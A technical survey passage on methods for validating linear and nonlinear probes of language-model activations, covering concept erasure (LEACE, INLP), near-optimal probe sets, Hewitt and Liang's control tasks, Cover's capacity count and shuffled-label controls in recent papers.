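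DirectProbe supports firmer conclusions about linear probes than about nonlinear ones. A linear probe that assigns the same label to every point in a cluster also assigns it to the cluster's entire convex hull, but a nonlinear probe's boundary can curve into the hull without misclassifying any training points. The method is a greedy heuristic, so it may not find the smallest number of clusters, and it uses only the training data.

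A researcher could use the same linear program to check an intervention. They would add the altered vector to the "singular" examples and test whether a linear probe can still separate them from the "plural" ones, then repeat the test with the vector among the "plural" examples instead. If a probe can separate the examples in both tests, some perfect linear probes classify the altered vector as singular and others classify it as plural. This happens in the three-coordinate network for (−y, y, z), which the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) classify differently. Sampling 30 probes did not reveal this difference.

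### Searching the near-optimal set

Linear programs can establish something about infinitely many probes by finding an extreme case instead of listing the probes. The same approach works for near-optimal sets. The researcher chooses a quantity, such as a model's prediction for one person, and finds its largest and smallest values among all models whose loss is within the margin e of the best. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods enumeration-free.

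For a probe, the natural quantity is its score on an altered activation vector h′. If the near-optimal set is the ellipsoid described earlier, the scores of its members range over

w*·h′ ± √(2e Σ h′ᵢ² / λᵢ)

Here h′ᵢ is the component of h′ along axis i. In the earlier example of a flat axis, e = 0.01, λ = 0.0001 and activations have a typical size of 0.01. If an intervention gives the vector a component of 0.5 along this axis, the range of scores extends at least 7 either side of the best probe's score. So even if the best probe now scores zero, other near-optimal probes score 7 and −7, although they were trained to output 1 or −1. An intervention that moves activations far outside their usual range is therefore unlikely to satisfy the ablate condition for the whole set.

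The same formula can test the ablate condition. With two labels and no constant term, a probe becomes less certain when its score moves closer to zero, so the condition is |w·h′| < |w·h|. This holds exactly when w·(h − h′) and w·(h + h′) are both positive or both negative. If the ranges of both expressions over the ellipsoid lie entirely on the same side of zero, every probe in the ellipsoid meets the condition.

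The ellipsoid is only an approximation for cross-entropy loss, but the researcher does not need it. Finding the largest value of w·h′ among the linear probes whose loss is below some limit is a convex problem, which standard software can solve exactly. If the loss is measured on the test set and the limit is Harding's threshold for success, the search covers all successful linear probes, not only the near-optimal ones. With few test sentences and many coordinates, w·h′ may have no upper bound, in which case the test set leaves some directions unconstrained.

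Langlade and colleagues list earlier methods for finding the range of predictions, feature importance or fairness in such sets. Several are for linear models with the logistic loss that probes use, but none is specific to probes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related method. It freezes the earlier layers of an image classifier, which measure how similar parts of an image are to stored examples called prototypes, then uses an ellipsoid to approximate the set of near-optimal logistic regressions on these similarities. These regressions are mathematically linear probes, but the aim is to let users correct the classifier, not to find out how a network uses its activations. The method would be straightforward to apply to a language model, though neither paper does so.

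Donnelly and colleagues' method can also show whether a feature is indispensable, by checking whether the ellipsoid contains a model that gives the feature zero weight. If there is no such model, every model in the ellipsoid uses the feature. In one example, some near-optimal models did not use a particular prototype, and removing it roughly doubled the weight on another. For a probe, the same check would show whether a coordinate of the activation vector is necessary or whether other coordinates can replace it.

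They also sample from the ellipsoid by starting at the best model and moving a random distance in a random direction. This produces more variety than changing seeds, but it can miss the extremes, which optimisation finds directly. Suppose e is again 0.01 and there are 100 axes, one with λ = 1 and 99 with λ = 0.0001. On average, 1% of the squared length of a random direction lies along the steep axis. In a direction with exactly this share, the boundary of the set is only 1.4 from the centre, compared with 14 along a flat axis.

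The calculations take little compute for most probes. The curvature matrix of a two-label probe on 768 coordinates, with a constant term, has about 590,000 entries, which take up a few megabytes. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own class. With this restriction, they computed the set in under 20 minutes for every combination of dataset and network they tried.

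### A proof about every new linear probe

We can answer some questions about linear probes without a search. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every label.

Suppose first that the average activation vector is the same for both labels. The loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss on the inputs with a given label is at least its loss at its average score on those inputs. Because the probe is linear, this average score is its score on the average activation vector, so it is the same for both labels. The probe therefore does no better than a constant guess of this score.

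Now suppose that the averages μ₁ and μ₀ differ. Begin with the best constant guess, which gives label 1 its overall probability p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is then

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is not zero, so giving the probe a small weight vector in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant guess.

The result leads to a method for erasing a property from the activations, also called LEACE. For two labels, let δ be μ₁ − μ₀, let μ be the overall average and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which is assumed to be invertible here. Each vector becomes

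r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a score from the best linear discriminant, and the formula subtracts this score along δ. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE measures the signal with a filter and removes it along the pattern. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine map that equalises the averages changes the activations by a smaller average squared distance.

The earlier example with noise, where h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, shows why INLP may need several rounds when one step would do. INLP first deletes the direction of the perfect probe, (1, −1), which leaves both coordinates equal to n + y/2. A new probe can still predict y with 69% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes everything that remains. LEACE takes one step, subtracting y from the first coordinate to leave (n, n). Deleting the component along the difference between the class averages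 also takes one step, and leaves (0, n). The average squared change is 3 for INLP, 1 for LEACE, and 2 for deleting the difference between averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single deletion along the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

The theorem covers infinitely many probes, which no sample can do, but it has limits:

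- It concerns the true averages. A researcher who equalises the averages on one sample will usually find small differences on new sentences.
- Nonlinear probes may still succeed. If the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, the averages can already be equal, in which case LEACE changes nothing and a multilayer probe can still be perfect.
- The theorem concerns convex losses, not accuracy. Suppose that a coordinate is −1 for 90% of the inputs with one label and 9 for the rest, and that for the other label it is 1 for 90% and −9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, but the sign of the coordinate gives the right label 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. Harding defines success by cross-entropy loss, so the theorem does cover linear probes that are successful in that sense, provided the threshold is below the loss of a constant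 guess.

### New probes and existing probes

INLP and LEACE concern whether a newly trained probe can recover the property from the altered activations. Harding's ablate condition instead requires existing probes, trained on the original activations, to become less certain. The two tests are easy to confuse, but passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

New probes can fail while existing probes remain confident. If a researcher shuffles the activation vectors among the sentences at random, a new probe cannot learn to predict the sentences' labels from them. But the vectors themselves are unchanged, so existing probes are on average as certain as before. The same can happen with LEACE. In the example with noise, suppose y = 1 and n = −1, so h = (0, −1). The existing probe (1, 0) gives a score of 0, meaning it is completely uncertain. LEACE changes the vector to (−1, −1), and the score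 becomes −1. The ablate condition therefore fails for this probe on this input, although no new probe could recover y from the altered activations.

An intervention can also make existing probes uncertain while new ones succeed. Suppose that an intervention in the three-coordinate network divides both copies of y by 100. Every perfect probe's score falls from ±1 to ±0.01, so the ablate condition holds for all of them. But a new probe with weights 100 times as large recovers y perfectly. The downstream system outputs the sign of the second coordinate, so its output does not change, and the researcher would again wrongly conclude that the network does not use y. The ablate condition can therefore be too easy to satisfy. Harding regards it as an advantage that small changes can satisfy the condition, because they are less likely to disturb other properties.

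One reason to test existing probes is that, like the downstream system, they do not adapt to the altered activations. But testing new probes can support a stronger conclusion. Belrose and colleagues argue that if no probe in a family can beat a constant guess, the model cannot use the property either, at least if the family is expressive enough relative to the model. The linear family often is not expressive enough, as the multilayer classifier's 85% accuracy after INLP suggests. It is therefore best to run both tests, and to include both linear and nonlinear probes among the new ones.

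The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Probes covered | Guarantee | Cost | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several trained probes | Any family | If 30 pass, at most 9.5% of probes drawn the same way fail (95% confidence) | One training run per probe | Probes that the sampling method rarely or never produces |
| INLP | Linear | The last new linear probe did no better than guessing | One training run per round, sometimes hundreds | Nonlinear readings, and subgroups of the data |
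| Dropout probe | One probe of any family | None | One training run, about two minutes for Tucker and colleagues | Interventions that cancel out in this probe's score |
| DirectProbe | Classifiers that fit the training labels | Exact test of linear separability, but heuristic clusters | Many linear programs | Curved boundaries, and performance on new inputs |
| Search of the near-optimal set | Linear | Exact or approximate extremes over the whole set | One optimisation per question | Nonlinear readings |
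| LEACE | New linear probes | None has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, if the averages are exactly equal | One formula | Nonlinear readings, and existing probes that remain confident |

The search also works for any nonlinear probe whose score is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the activations, such as the quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor consider. But the curvature matrix for a quadratic probe on 768 coordinates would have nearly 90 billion entries, so the researcher would probably have to reduce the number of coordinates first. The loss of a multilayer probe is not convex in its weights, so a standard solver may miss the extremes, and researchers still have to rely mainly on samples.

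## Control tasks with random labels and the selectivity of a probe

A probe learns from its training labels as well as from the activation vectors, so a high score has two possible explanations. The activations may already separate nouns from verbs, leaving the probe little to learn. Or they may only identify the word at each position, and the probe may have learned from the labels which words are usually nouns.

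*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe could learn on its own. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels that are random but fixed for each word. The network cannot have learned anything about these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

The problem is most severe for flexible probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, illustrates it with an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose activations take only two values. Suppose all three parts of speech are equally common, and the network gives one value to every Q word and the other to every R or S word. A probe given only these values has to guess between R and S, so it gets two thirds of the words right. Real activation vectors usually also reveal which word they came from. A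 probe can then memorise which words are R and which are S, and reach 100% accuracy even though the network doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Building the control task

The construction depends on the difference between a word type and a word token. "The cat saw the dog" contains five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists have annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags and with syntax trees. The control task for parts of speech works as follows:

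1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, independently of all other types. The probability of each tag is its frequency among the tokens of the real task.
2. Label every token with the tag drawn for its type, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe on the same activation vectors with these labels, using the same architecture and settings as for the real task.
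4. Test both probes on held-out sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". If the random draw gives "run" the tag for prepositions, both tokens are labeled as prepositions in the control task. Drawing tags by their real frequencies keeps the mix of labels similar in the two tasks, so always guessing the most common tag works about equally well on both. Hewitt and Liang say the exact distribution is not crucial.

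The labels must be assigned to word types at random, because the network might otherwise have learned to encode them in its activations during training. All tokens of a type must share a label, since if each token had its own random label, every probe would score at chance on held-out tokens. With one label per type, a probe can succeed by recovering the word type from the activation vector and storing a label for each type.

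A control task can also assign random labels to recurring units other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns one random label to each position in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Even a probe that memorises perfectly cannot know the random label of a word type that is missing from the training set. If p is the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training set, the highest accuracy one can expect is

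ceiling = p + (1 − p) × chance

For example, if p were 97% and chance were 13%, the ceiling would be 97.4%. The paper does not give the ceiling for its own data, but one of its probes reached about 95.5% on the control task, so the ceiling cannot be much lower.

When none of the word types in the test set occur in the training set, a probe can't be expected to beat chance on the control task, so low control accuracy doesn't show whether the probe can memorise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) therefore argues that the control is unnecessary for a probe tested only on new words. But *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies the control to short word sequences, none of which appear in both the training and test sets. Its control probes did worse than always guessing the average, so selectivity was higher than the score on the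 real task.

### A control task for syntax

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word except the root links to a parent word, and the real task is to predict the parent's position. In "The boy holds the keys", the parent of "boy" is "holds", the third word, so the correct answer is 3.

The researcher cannot simply assign a random position to each word type, because position 20 does not exist in a sentence of five words. Each type instead gets one of three behaviours, with equal probability:

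- attach to itself
- attach to the first word of the sentence
- attach to the last word of the sentence

If "boy" gets the last of these, the correct answer for "boy" is 5 in the example and 12 in a sentence of twelve words. The answers may not form a tree, but this doesn't matter because both tasks score each word separately.

A probe has to store less for each word type in the dependency-edge control than in the part-of-speech control. Storing one of three equally likely behaviours takes about 1.6 bits, and a random guess is right at least a third of the time. A selectivity of 5 for dependency edges is therefore not equivalent to a selectivity of 5 for parts of speech.

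### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers that read each sentence in both directions. Researchers have since moved on to transformers, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how selectivity can differ between probes that seem equally good.

They trained linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers on up to 39,832 sentences. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each possible parent by multiplying coordinates of the two words' activation vectors, using one table of weights. The multilayer probes had 1,000 units per hidden layer by default. The table shows accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity, for activations from ELMo's first layer. A few selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two accuracies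 because of rounding.

| Task and probe | Default settings | Dropout of 40% | Settings chosen using selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Parts of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
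| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the default probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on random labels. A probe that can memorise so many more words could easily have gained the 0.1 points that way, so the gain is not good evidence that ELMo encodes some part-of-speech information nonlinearly, though it might seem so from the real accuracies alone. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, since it got 71.2% of the random labels right.

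On dependency edges, the multilayer probes had a clearer advantage on the real task, 3 to 5 points with default settings. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and accept that a multilayer probe may sometimes be the right choice. However, the default probe with one hidden layer was slightly better at the random task than at the real one, so its selectivity was negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* also reports negative selectivity, for a word's depth in the dependency tree and the length of its link to its parent. The paper's explanation is that a linear probe can read off word identity easily, whereas these two properties depend more on context.

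The text of Hewitt and Liang's paper gives the default bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, but their results table lists 16.7 for the version with dropout and 6.6 for the default probe.

### Which restrictions made probes more selective

Reducing the number of hidden units worked best for parts of speech. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the probe with one hidden layer lost 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the hidden layers researchers commonly used, with several hundred units, were much larger than necessary, a finding that fits the Size Constraint.

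The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. A linear probe of rank 10 first reduces the activation vector to 10 numbers and then computes 45 scores from them. A probe with 10 hidden units does the same, but with a nonlinear step in between. If the activation vectors have 1,000 coordinates, both probes have 10,450 weights, not counting constants. The nonlinear step raised accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and by 16.6 points on random labels. The probe with 10 hidden units also memorised more than the full linear probe, which would have 45,000 weights.

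Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at the right strength, especially for dependency edges. But a researcher would have to search for that strength, because it was not obvious in advance.

Hewitt and Liang also tried training probes on 10% or 1% of the sentences, because they expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary. This raised selectivity for parts of speech but considerably reduced accuracy on the real task for dependency edges. Part of the gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task.

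Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not consistently make them more selective. It raised the selectivity of the linear and bilinear probes, and the bilinear probe with dropout has the highest selectivity for dependency edges in the table. But for parts of speech, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the multilayer probes, which became better at the control task. This may be because the redundancy that Tucker and colleagues' dropout probes used also applies to word identity, so dropout doesn't stop a probe from memorising. Early stopping had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech, although it made multilayer probes more selective for dependency edges.

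The linear probes, which were more selective, also made different mistakes from the multilayer probes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, and compared their errors on parts of speech. The multilayer probes were better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", while the linear probes were better at recognising singular proper nouns. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probes often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probes detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them, which the linear probes were less able to do. If so, these errors came from how the multilayer probes had learned to use the activations, not from ELMo itself.

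### Comparing two layers

Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity and added an LSTM layer with random weights, which receives the same word vectors as ELMo's first layer.

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
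| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives its accuracy on the random labels, which was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Word identity is therefore easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity and not from a better representation of parts of speech.

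This is only a hypothesis. The control accuracies show that probes on the first layer have easier access to word identity, but not that they rely on it to predict parts of speech. The blog post says the result is consistent with the hypothesis but "merely reopens the question".

Probes on ELMo's second layer are about as accurate as probes on the untrained layer, 0.3 points ahead with a linear probe and 0.1 points behind with a multilayer one. But the linear probe's selectivity is 10.8 points higher on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer must rely on something ELMo learned in training, because they have less access to word identity and are just as accurate. This is reasonable, although a linear probe that gets 65.2% of random labels right still has considerable access to word identity.

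Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer was more selective for all probes and both tasks, but in their results the bilinear probe on dependency edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. This difference probably means little. The paper gives two accuracies for the default bilinear probe on the first layer, 89.0% and 89.7%, in different tables.

### Counting the labellings a linear probe can fit

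A family of probes has high capacity if its members can fit many labellings of the same inputs. The real labels are only one labelling, and they may be unusually easy to fit because words with the same part of speech tend to have similar activations. A random labelling is a sample from all the possible ones, so a family that fits it well can probably fit most of the others.

For linear probes and two labels, there is an exact count. Suppose that N activation vectors with d coordinates are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to give each vector one of two labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these that a linear probe without a constant term can fit perfectly:

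C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N − 1 choose i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof, which adds one vector at a time. Take a labelling of the first N vectors that some linear probe fits. If one of the probes that fit it has a boundary passing exactly through the new vector, tilting that boundary slightly can put the new vector on either side. The old labelling then leads to two new ones. Otherwise, every probe that fits the old labelling puts the new vector on the same side, and there is only one new labelling. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given vector removes one dimension of freedom, so the first case applies to C(N, d − 1) labellings. Therefore

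C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A single vector can have either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and repeated use of this rule gives the formula.

If N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient for N − 1 and equals 2^(N−1). The count is then 2^N, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. If N is 2d, the sum includes half of the binomial coefficients for 2d − 1. By symmetry, these add up to half the total, so a linear probe can fit exactly half of the labellings. For example, it can fit 8 of the 16 labellings of four vectors in a plane.

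In high dimensions, the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none as the number of vectors grows. With 768 coordinates, a probe can fit more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,400 vectors, half of those of 1,536 vectors, and fewer than 0.01% of those of 1,700. Cover therefore describes a linear classifier as having a capacity of two random patterns per weight.

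If every word type had the same activation vector in all contexts, N would be the number of types, and a linear probe could memorise random two-way labels for about 1,500 of them without error. This count explains why a linear probe can memorise so much when activation vectors have hundreds of coordinates. It cannot predict the 71.2% that Hewitt and Liang measured, because their task has 45 labels, the vectors for a word vary with context, and a probe can get most tokens right by memorising only the most common words.

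The same formula, with d replaced by the number of weights, applies to curved boundaries if the probe's score is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the activations. A quadratic probe on 768 coordinates has 296,065 coefficients, so it could fit half of the labellings of 592,130 vectors in suitably general position. The formula does not cover multilayer probes, because training also changes their hidden layers.

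Cover's argument can also be used to estimate how often successful probes can disagree. A new vector is ambiguous if the probes that fit the training labels do not all put it on the same side of the boundary. By the reasoning in the proof, this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) labellings that a linear probe can fit. With 768 coordinates and ten times as many training vectors (7,680), the ratio is about 11%, so linear probes that fit the training labels perfectly could still disagree about roughly one new vector in nine. This figure is for arbitrary labels. As Cover notes, it does not account for the fact that real categories tend to form clusters and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap.

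### Rademacher complexity

Cover's count concerns perfect fits. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in statistical learning theory, also gives credit for partial ones. For a family of probes that output +1 or −1, and n activation vectors, it is

R = E[ max over g of (1/n) Σ σ_i g(h_i) ]

Each σ_i is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the maximum is over every probe g in the family. If the best probe gets a share a of the random labels right, the quantity inside the brackets is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. The complexity is therefore 1 if the family can fit every labelling, and close to 0 if the best probe does little better than guessing. For linear probes on vectors in general position, Cover's count implies that the complexity is 1 when there are no more vectors than coordinates.

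The measure sets a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new inputs than on its training set, and the limit is tighter when the complexity is lower. Calculating the measure exactly is usually infeasible because it requires finding the best classifier in a large family for every set of random labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains part of a network to predict random labels and uses how well that part predicts them as a substitute.

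A control task is a similar substitute. Rademacher complexity assigns a random label to each example and measures the fit on those same examples, whereas a control task assigns a random label to each word type and measures accuracy on new tokens. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained layer and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer, because a probe can tell words apart more easily in the untrained layer.

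A model that can memorise its training labels has not necessarily done so. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes experiments in which many neural networks fitted random labels perfectly, which puts their Rademacher complexity close to 1 and makes the resulting bound on generalisation error useless. Such networks can still do well on new examples when trained on real labels. Similarly, a control accuracy of 92.8% shows that a multilayer probe could have memorised a large vocabulary, but not that it reached 97.3% on real parts of speech by doing so.

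### Harding's reading of control tasks

Harding treats control tasks as a way to narrow the set of plausible proxies for the downstream system. Harding argues that this system could not be decoding a property by memorising its labels, so a probe that might have succeeded by memorising is not a plausible model of the system. On this account, researchers keep a probe only if no probe with the same architecture and settings can succeed at the control task.

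Harding describes a filter that each probe passes or fails, but selectivity is a matter of degree, and Hewitt and Liang do not propose a cutoff. A strict filter would probably reject every probe they tried, since even the linear probe of rank 10 got 64.0% of the random part-of-speech labels right. A researcher therefore has to choose a cutoff. For the part-of-speech probes in the table, a cutoff of 75% on control accuracy would keep all three linear probes and reject all the multilayer ones. A cutoff of 85% would also keep the multilayer probes with 10 hidden units. Accuracy on the real task is little help in choosing between these cutoffs, because all the probes scored 97.0% to 97.5%.

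The filter also accepts or rejects whole families of probes. In the three-coordinate network, the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same architecture, so they pass or fail together, even though only the second reads the same direction as the network. A control task can therefore help to decide whether multilayer probes belong in the set of successful proxies, but it can't show which direction the network reads.

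A control task does not test the assumption that the network decodes without memorising. A downstream system usually has far more weights than a probe and could use some of them to store responses to particular words, such as nouns with irregular plurals. If it does, filtering probes by selectivity may exclude the ones that most resemble it.

Harding mentions in a footnote that researchers could also constrain probes by comparing the Rademacher complexity of the functions a probe's architecture can compute with that of the functions the downstream system's architecture can. This would allow a probe some capacity to memorise if the downstream system has it too. In practice, they would have to estimate both complexities, for example by training each architecture on random labels.

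## What a random-label control leaves open

Hewitt and Liang's random-label control gives each word type one fixed random label. Some papers that cite it shuffle the labels of individual examples instead, so two occurrences of a word can get different labels. Even the most flexible probe then scores at chance on new examples, so the researcher can't tell from this control whether the probe could have memorised the real labels.

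### Labels that recur and labels that do not

Suppose that the shuffled label of a test example is independent of its activation vector and of everything in the training set. Let π_k be the share of test examples with label k, and let q_k be the share for which the probe answers k. Then

expected accuracy = Σ π_k q_k

If test labels are assigned at random, independently of a probe's predictions, the probe's expected accuracy is never higher than the share of the most common label. With two equally common labels, it is ½q₁ + ½q₂ = ½ for any probe, where q₁ and q₂ are the fractions of its predictions that go to each label.

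Two probes can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Suppose noun and verb labels are equally common, every test word also occurs in training, and each probe labels 95% of new tokens correctly. One is a lookup table that recovers the word from the activation vector and returns the label that word most often had in training. The other reads a single coordinate in which the network separates nouns from verbs, and it cannot store anything about individual words.

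| Probe | Real labels | One random label per word | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Single coordinate | 95% | about 50% | 50% |

The control task gives the lookup table a selectivity of −5 and the single-coordinate probe about 45. With shuffled labels, the gap is 45 for both, which is just their accuracy minus chance.

Shuffling the labels measures a probe's capacity if the researcher reports accuracy on the training examples, as in Rademacher complexity. Comparing losses on held-out examples can be misleading. A probe that has memorised shuffled labels may give one label a probability of 0.99 on a new example. It is right half the time, so its average loss is 3.3 bits, whereas a probe that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. A researcher who subtracts the real loss from the shuffled loss could therefore give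 the best score to the probe that overfits most.

Shuffled labels are still useful for finding errors. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires running the whole analysis on random labels, and treats a positive result as a sign of a leak between training and test data. The same run can also expose selection bias. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 100 attention heads, tests each on 100 examples, and reports only the best score. Under shuffled labels, each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the heads are independent, the best will be about 62%, not 50%. The control reveals the bias only if the researcher repeats both the training and the selection on shuffled labels.

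Many shuffles together give a significance test. If B shuffles produce r scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

The researcher has to retrain the probe for each shuffle. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, this test produced false positives 2.0% to 2.5% of the time. Resampling the test items while keeping the same trained probe produced them up to 8.7% of the time, because it ignored the variation from training.

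Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and test the probe on the real ones. Its expected accuracy is still 50% for two balanced labels, but individual runs can be far from that. Suppose the activation is a single number that equals the real label, 1 or −1. The probe learns the right rule and scores 100% if slightly more than half of the positive activations get a positive shuffled label, but learns the opposite rule and scores 0% if slightly fewer than half do. A single run is therefore a poor control, and a score that counts distance from chance in either direction can be high even when the training labels are meaningless. This helps explain how Noël's random-label directions could come close to the published scores for detecting evaluations.

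### Two recent uses of shuffled labels

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, asked whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, use their representations of an agent's beliefs to choose its next action. They built a grid game in which two agents hold levers that open gates, and a third has to pass through both gates. Versions of the game differ in whether an agent can see the event that matters to it, such as the third agent passing its gate. They trained linear probes on individual attention heads for three properties they call belief, knowledge and intent.

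For the control, they retrained the probes with "randomly permuted" labels. They don't mention keeping the label fixed for any unit, so they appear to have shuffled the labels of individual examples. For three models and three properties, the probes' average accuracy was 91.6% to 100% with the true labels and 47.4% to 52.0% with the permuted ones. They call the difference selectivity and report values of at least 43 points. But any probe would score close to 50% with permuted labels, so the difference adds almost no information to the accuracy with true labels.

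According to the paper, the main probes each learned from about 333 activation vectors. A head has 320 coordinates in Gemma-4 and 128 in Qwen2-VL. By Cover's count, if the vectors are in general position, a linear probe with a constant term could fit nearly every labelling of the training set in Gemma-4 and almost none in Qwen2-VL. The penalty on the weights would reduce this difference somewhat. The permuted-label accuracies for belief, 50.7% and 47.6%, don't reveal the difference.

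The control does not rule out spurious correlations, though Majumdar and colleagues also claim that it does. They argue that a probe exploiting such correlations should do well with permuted labels too. But suppose that every example with one label contained a phrase that no other example contained. A probe that detected only the phrase would be perfectly accurate on the true labels. Permuting the labels would break their link with the phrase just as it would break their link with belief, so the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%, as would that of a probe for belief.

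Other experiments in the paper address this problem better. Some captions for agents who could not see the event contained an extra clause about their ignorance, and the images differed too. Removing both differences changed the best probe's accuracy by no more than 2 points, and a probe that could use only the clause stayed near chance. This is good evidence that neither difference explains the probes' success. But the probes could still rely on the contrast between the true and false statements in the text, so the experiments do not show that they detected belief rather than some other feature of the wording.

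In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) drew a narrower conclusion from their shuffle. They asked language models how much responsibility or blame an agent deserved, and trained linear probes in five of the models for five properties that psychologists consider relevant, such as whether the agent acted intentionally. For the control, they permuted the training labels within each fold and left the test labels unchanged. The control probes stayed near chance, while probes trained on the real labels approached 90% accuracy for intention and obligation in the three larger models. They infer that the real probes' success depends on the match between labels and activations and doesn't come from label frequencies or the fitting procedure alone, a claim that a shuffle can support.

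The study guards against memorisation mainly through its choice of test data. For its original stories, it trained probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on an eighth, so remembering the details of a traffic accident would not help with a military strike. It divided the stories adapted from Reddit posts between training and test sets at random. Each Reddit story comes with one question about responsibility and one about blame, and the agent's properties are the same for both. If one question were in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could succeed by recognising the story. Shuffling the labels question by question would not reveal this, but giving each story one fixed random label would.

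### Is memorising a problem?

Whether memorisation is a problem depends on what the probe is meant to measure. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues recommend using probes to estimate mutual information. For that purpose, rejecting the most accurate probe because it has too much capacity makes the estimate worse.

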